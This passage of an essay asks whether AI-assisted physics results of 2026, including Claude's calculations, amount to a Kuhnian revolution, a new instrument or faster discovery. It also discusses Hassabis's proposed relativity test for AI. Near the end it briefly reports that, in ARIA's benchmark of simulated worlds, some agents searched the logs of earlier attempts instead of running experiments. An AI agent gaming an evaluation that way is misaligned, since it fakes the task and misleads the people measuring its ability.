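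It would be evidence of a revolution of this kind if textbooks redefined a basic term, or if physicists dropped old questions that no longer made sense, such as how fast the Earth moves through the ether. Such a revolution can take years to become clear, but there is no sign that Claude's results have started one. Both results use the same concepts that physicists used to pose the problems.

Kuhn called such work "puzzle-solving". A puzzle, in his sense, must have an assured solution, and there must be rules about which answers and methods are acceptable. Curing cancer isn't a puzzle in this sense, because there may be no cure. But the coefficient b had to be positive, negative or zero, and the best possible bootstrap limit had to be some number, whether or not anybody could find it. When scientists fail to solve a puzzle, their colleagues doubt them rather than the theory. Nobody finished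 the three-loop calculation for more than twenty years, and no physicist took that as evidence against 𝒩 = 4 super Yang-Mills.

Kuhn thought that nearly all scientists, including the best, spend nearly all their time on puzzles, so calling work puzzle-solving isn't an insult. The description also fits Giorgio Parisi's work on jamming. Skuse (2026) reports in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* that Parisi and Francesco Zamponi solved their problem with Claude's help and not with a radical new theory. The article's headline includes the remark that the work "significantly shifted my perspective on what these models can achieve in theoretical physics", which describes a change of mind about the models rather than about jamming.

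AI may be more likely to change a field's standards than its concepts. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians argued for years about whether a proof too long for a person to check was a proof. If physicists came to accept values like b because two AI calculations agreed, although nobody had followed either of them, they would have changed their standard for knowing a result, which is part of a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. But in late November they were still waiting for independent review of both results, as the current standard requires.

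### When a puzzle turns into an anomaly

Puzzle-solving can also lead to a revolution. Kuhn argued that scientists notice anomalies only when they have precise expectations, which they get from normal science. In the 1890s physicists at Germany's national measurement institute studied the light from hot ovens, partly to give the lighting industry a reliable standard. By 1900 their measurements clearly disagreed with the accepted formula at long wavelengths. Max Planck found a formula that fitted, and derived it by dividing energy into small units. This was the start of quantum theory, although Kuhn argued in a later book that Planck didn't yet believe energy really came in lumps.

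Theorists can find anomalies without measuring anything. Hawking's question about black holes and information came out of a calculation with existing theories. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new frameworks. They give a related example, the Schwarzschild metric, which was found soon after general relativity. It is technically just a solution of Einstein's equations, but it revealed black holes and their horizons, and so changed how physicists understood the theory.

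So a large number of solved puzzles could well expose an anomaly. To judge whether Claude's two were good candidates, we can imagine the opposite answers. If b had been positive, physicists would have concluded that the transition is gradual at weak coupling and becomes abrupt somewhere on the way to strong coupling. The 2003 paper had allowed for that, so the result would have been interesting but not a crisis. A bootstrap limit below c/12 would have been more dramatic, because it would have ruled out gravity without matter in that simplified universe. But the numerical estimate of c/9.1 had already made such a limit very unlikely.

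Someone also has to recognise an anomaly as one, and astronomers spent decades attributing the oddities in Mercury's orbit to a missing planet. AI models may have the same weakness. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to Science and Technology Daily, it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. A model that patches every case separately will never detect a problem with the overall theory. However, this model was specialised for orbits, so the result is only weak evidence about Claude.

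Mullainathan was more impressed when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May. He called it a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it still built on ideas from the literature. Conceptual change is evidently a matter of degree, and a field can gain a few new concepts without a revolution. Shalyt and colleagues wrote in July that no AI had yet made a discovery of the kind they consider most fundamental, which introduces a new principle or mathematical framework. Both November results fit their category of new solutions, so they don't change that conclusion.

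### New instruments

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that Kuhn's book had led people to overlook revolutions driven by new tools. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), he argued that new tools start new directions in science much more often than new concepts do. New concepts explain what is already known in a new way, while new tools let scientists discover things that then need explaining. Dyson counted seven revolutions driven by concepts in the past five centuries and about twenty driven by tools.

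The historian Peter Galison's *Image and Logic*, also from 1997, makes a more detailed case for the importance of instruments. It follows particle physicists from cloud chambers to electronic detectors. Galison found that theories, experiments and instruments tend to change at different times, so physicists can replace a theory and keep using the same detectors, or get new detectors without changing the theory.

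The telescope is an example of what Dyson had in mind. In January 1610 Galileo saw points of light beside Jupiter that moved from night to night, and realised that they were moons. Nobody had been wondering how many moons Jupiter had. The evidence for a revolution of this kind is that many people use the new instrument to pursue questions that would have been pointless before.

There is some precedent for calling an AI model an instrument in this sense, even though a calculation only works out what the equations already imply, while a telescope collects light from outside. Galison writes at length about Monte Carlo simulation, a way of calculating with random numbers that scientists developed for nuclear weapons, and shows that physicists had trouble deciding whether it was theory or experiment.

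Calculations can also surprise the people who run them. In the 1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used an early computer to simulate a row of weights joined by springs whose force wasn't quite proportional to their stretch. They expected the energy to spread over all the possible vibrations. Instead, nearly all of it returned to the vibration where it started. Explaining this took years and opened up a new area of research.

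Claude's November results answer questions that physicists had been asking for years, so they don't yet meet Dyson's description. They do show that the tool works on problems of this type, and one next step would be to find out what property of a theory makes its transition abrupt or continuous. In 2006 two of the five physicists who wrote the 2003 paper, Papadodimas and Van Raamsdonk, worked with Hsien-Hang Shieh on a theory of gluons in two dimensions of space and found a continuous transition. In three dimensions, the transition is abrupt both for gluons alone and, according to Claude's calculation, for the 𝒩 = 4 theory. When each case took experts years, there was little point in asking what makes the difference. If a case now costs a few thousand dollars, somebody could work through fifty theories and look for a pattern. An unexpected pattern would be a small example of a revolution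 driven by a tool.

The number of people who can use the tool matters too. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a 16-year-old high-school student used her own AI system on a laptop to solve some conjectures in combinatorics in November. That is better evidence of a widely useful tool than anything a company does with its own model.

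### Counting discoveries

Carl Franzen's main claim in VentureBeat is about speed. He writes that a landmark conjecture in mathematics used to be resolved perhaps once a decade, then lists results that AI helped to produce in ten days of November. They include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two major results about how hard formulas are to compute, a proposed definition of the Standard Model of particle physics, and a candidate framework for quantum gravity. Franzen writes that humans still set the agenda, "yet the threshold has clearly been crossed".

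This comparison exaggerates the change, because it counts only landmarks from the past but includes minor results and unproved proposals from the present. A fairer comparison, limited to mathematics, also shows a huge change. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven prize problems in 2000. Mathematicians solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in the next 26 years, and then AI settled two, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, in less than three months. Because the list dates from 2000, the problems could not have been picked to favor AI. Two is a small number, but the result is hard to attribute to luck.

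Fixed lists help because announcements can be misleading. In February 2014 the team behind NASA's Kepler space telescope announced 715 planets around other stars in one day, when astronomers knew of only about a thousand. The rate of discovery really had jumped, without a new concept of a planet. But the telescope had recorded the signals over several years, and the team could announce so many at once because it had found a statistical way to confirm them in bulk.

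Theoretical physics has no agreed list of major problems like the Clay Mathematics Institute's, and two results are too few to show a trend. If physicists had always solved four problems of this size a year, at random times, the chance of two or more solutions in a given month would be about 4.5 per cent. The chance of at least one such month in a year would be 42 per cent, so two solutions in one month would not be unusual.

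The year's other successes with AI, such as the graviton interactions, jamming and nine loops, strengthen the case. But people noticed them because AI was involved, and a fair count would also include the problems that physicists solved without AI and those on which AI failed. Kagan-Kans reported that the leading models' scores on Suvrat Raju's benchmark have risen, but experts had already solved all of its problems, so the rise shows growing ability rather than more discoveries. The growth in physics papers doesn't settle the matter either, because a paper need not contain much of a discovery. A rise in the rate at which physics problems are solved is likely, but nobody has measured it yet.

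### Relativity from a 1911 library

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis suggested a test for artificial general intelligence. Researchers would train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the model has to come up with special relativity.

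Both versions test only whether AI can replace concepts, as in Kuhn's revolutions. A model could fail both completely and still finish a hundred three-loop calculations, so they don't measure whether AI is a good instrument or speeds up discovery.

The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, dates Einstein's crucial idea, that acceleration mimics gravity, to 1907. Einstein published it that year, so it would be in the training data of a model with that cutoff. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's premises. It might even avoid an error that took Einstein two years to find. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

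Zahavy doubts that a language model could produce the premises. Newton's theory agreed with almost every measurement, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. Einstein instead imagined what a person would feel in an accelerating box, and Zahavy argues that a language model can't do this because it has no physical experience. His argument explains how Einstein reached the premises but doesn't show that this is the only way to reach them. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice the conflict between Maxwell's equations and Newton's idea of time. Testing his claim would require a model trained only on texts from 1906 or earlier.

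General relativity is also an unusual case for Kuhn's theory, because astronomers weren't in a crisis about gravity. Shalyt and colleagues write that a Kuhnian revolution requires a crisis, but Kuhn said in a postscript to the second edition that a crisis was only the usual prelude.

Several people have tried versions of the test, with poor results. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. According to Science and Technology Daily, which draws on a report in *Nature*, he described experiments such as the photoelectric effect to the model, and even gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. It once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but it mostly failed, imitating the style of old physics books without following the physics.

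These failures show very little about the best AI, because the historical models are too weak at basic science to be expected to discover relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 54 billion tokens of historical English text, while today's leading models are trained on trillions. It got 43 per cent right on a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 per cent. A model trained on pre-1900 text got 37 per cent, and a small modern one got 77 per cent.

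The text is also poorly suited to the task. Nearly 98 per cent of it comes from one large collection of digitised books, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13 per cent. All the text is in English, although Planck and Einstein published mainly in German. Adding more text also lets in modern material through wrong dates and library notes. One model with a 1930 cut-off correctly named the American president of 1936.

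A fair test would therefore need a much larger library in several languages, with nothing from after the cut-off, and a model about as able as today's best. The organisers shouldn't give hints, such as the lift, that only seem relevant in hindsight. They should keep the choice of discovery secret from the model's developers and let the model request any experiment that was possible at the time. The model also has to pick out its own best answer, because if it gives a thousand answers and a person who has read Einstein finds the good one, the person has done the hardest part.

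Marking the answer wouldn't be simple either. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a rival theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity. It got Mercury's orbit wrong and predicted that gravity doesn't bend light, which the eclipse of 1919 contradicted. A model that came up with Nordström's theory from texts available in 1911 would show a lot of originality but fail a test that accepts only general relativity.

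Researchers can avoid the library problem by inventing a world with its own laws, which no model can have read about. ARIA (2026), a British government research funding agency, describes a benchmark in which AI agents have to work out the hidden rules of a simulated world. In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. Shalyt and colleagues suggest using both invented worlds and historical tests. They argue that if AI passed both and still found no new fundamental theory of the real world, the remaining theories might be too complex to find or impossible to test.

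### Disputes about facts and about words

Franzen writes that AI has crossed a threshold, while Zahavy writes that language models can't make the leap that a new theory requires. Both could be right, because Franzen is mainly talking about speed and Zahavy about concepts. If they disagreed about whether to call 2026 a revolution, they would have to settle it by saying what they mean by the word rather than by experiment.

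Other disputes are about facts. In September von Hippel wrote that he had heard well-informed people say confidently that models like Claude wouldn't even do impressive work in physics. The nine-loop calculation had already shown that they were wrong, and the November results confirmed it. The article in 虎嗅网 says that no current AI could discover special relativity from the knowledge of 1901, because it can't question its starting assumptions. Matthew Schwartz expects AI to do most of the creative steps in physics by next summer. These two views differ on what AI can do, so a fair version of Hassabis's test, or waiting, could show which is closer to the truth.

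Shalyt and colleagues ask whether it would be a paradigm shift if an AI model suddenly became far better at predicting nature but nobody could say why. People could agree on everything the model does and still disagree about the answer, because they may mean different things by "paradigm shift". Kuhn defined a paradigm as something a community of scientists shares, so the answer would partly depend on whether a community has to consist of people.
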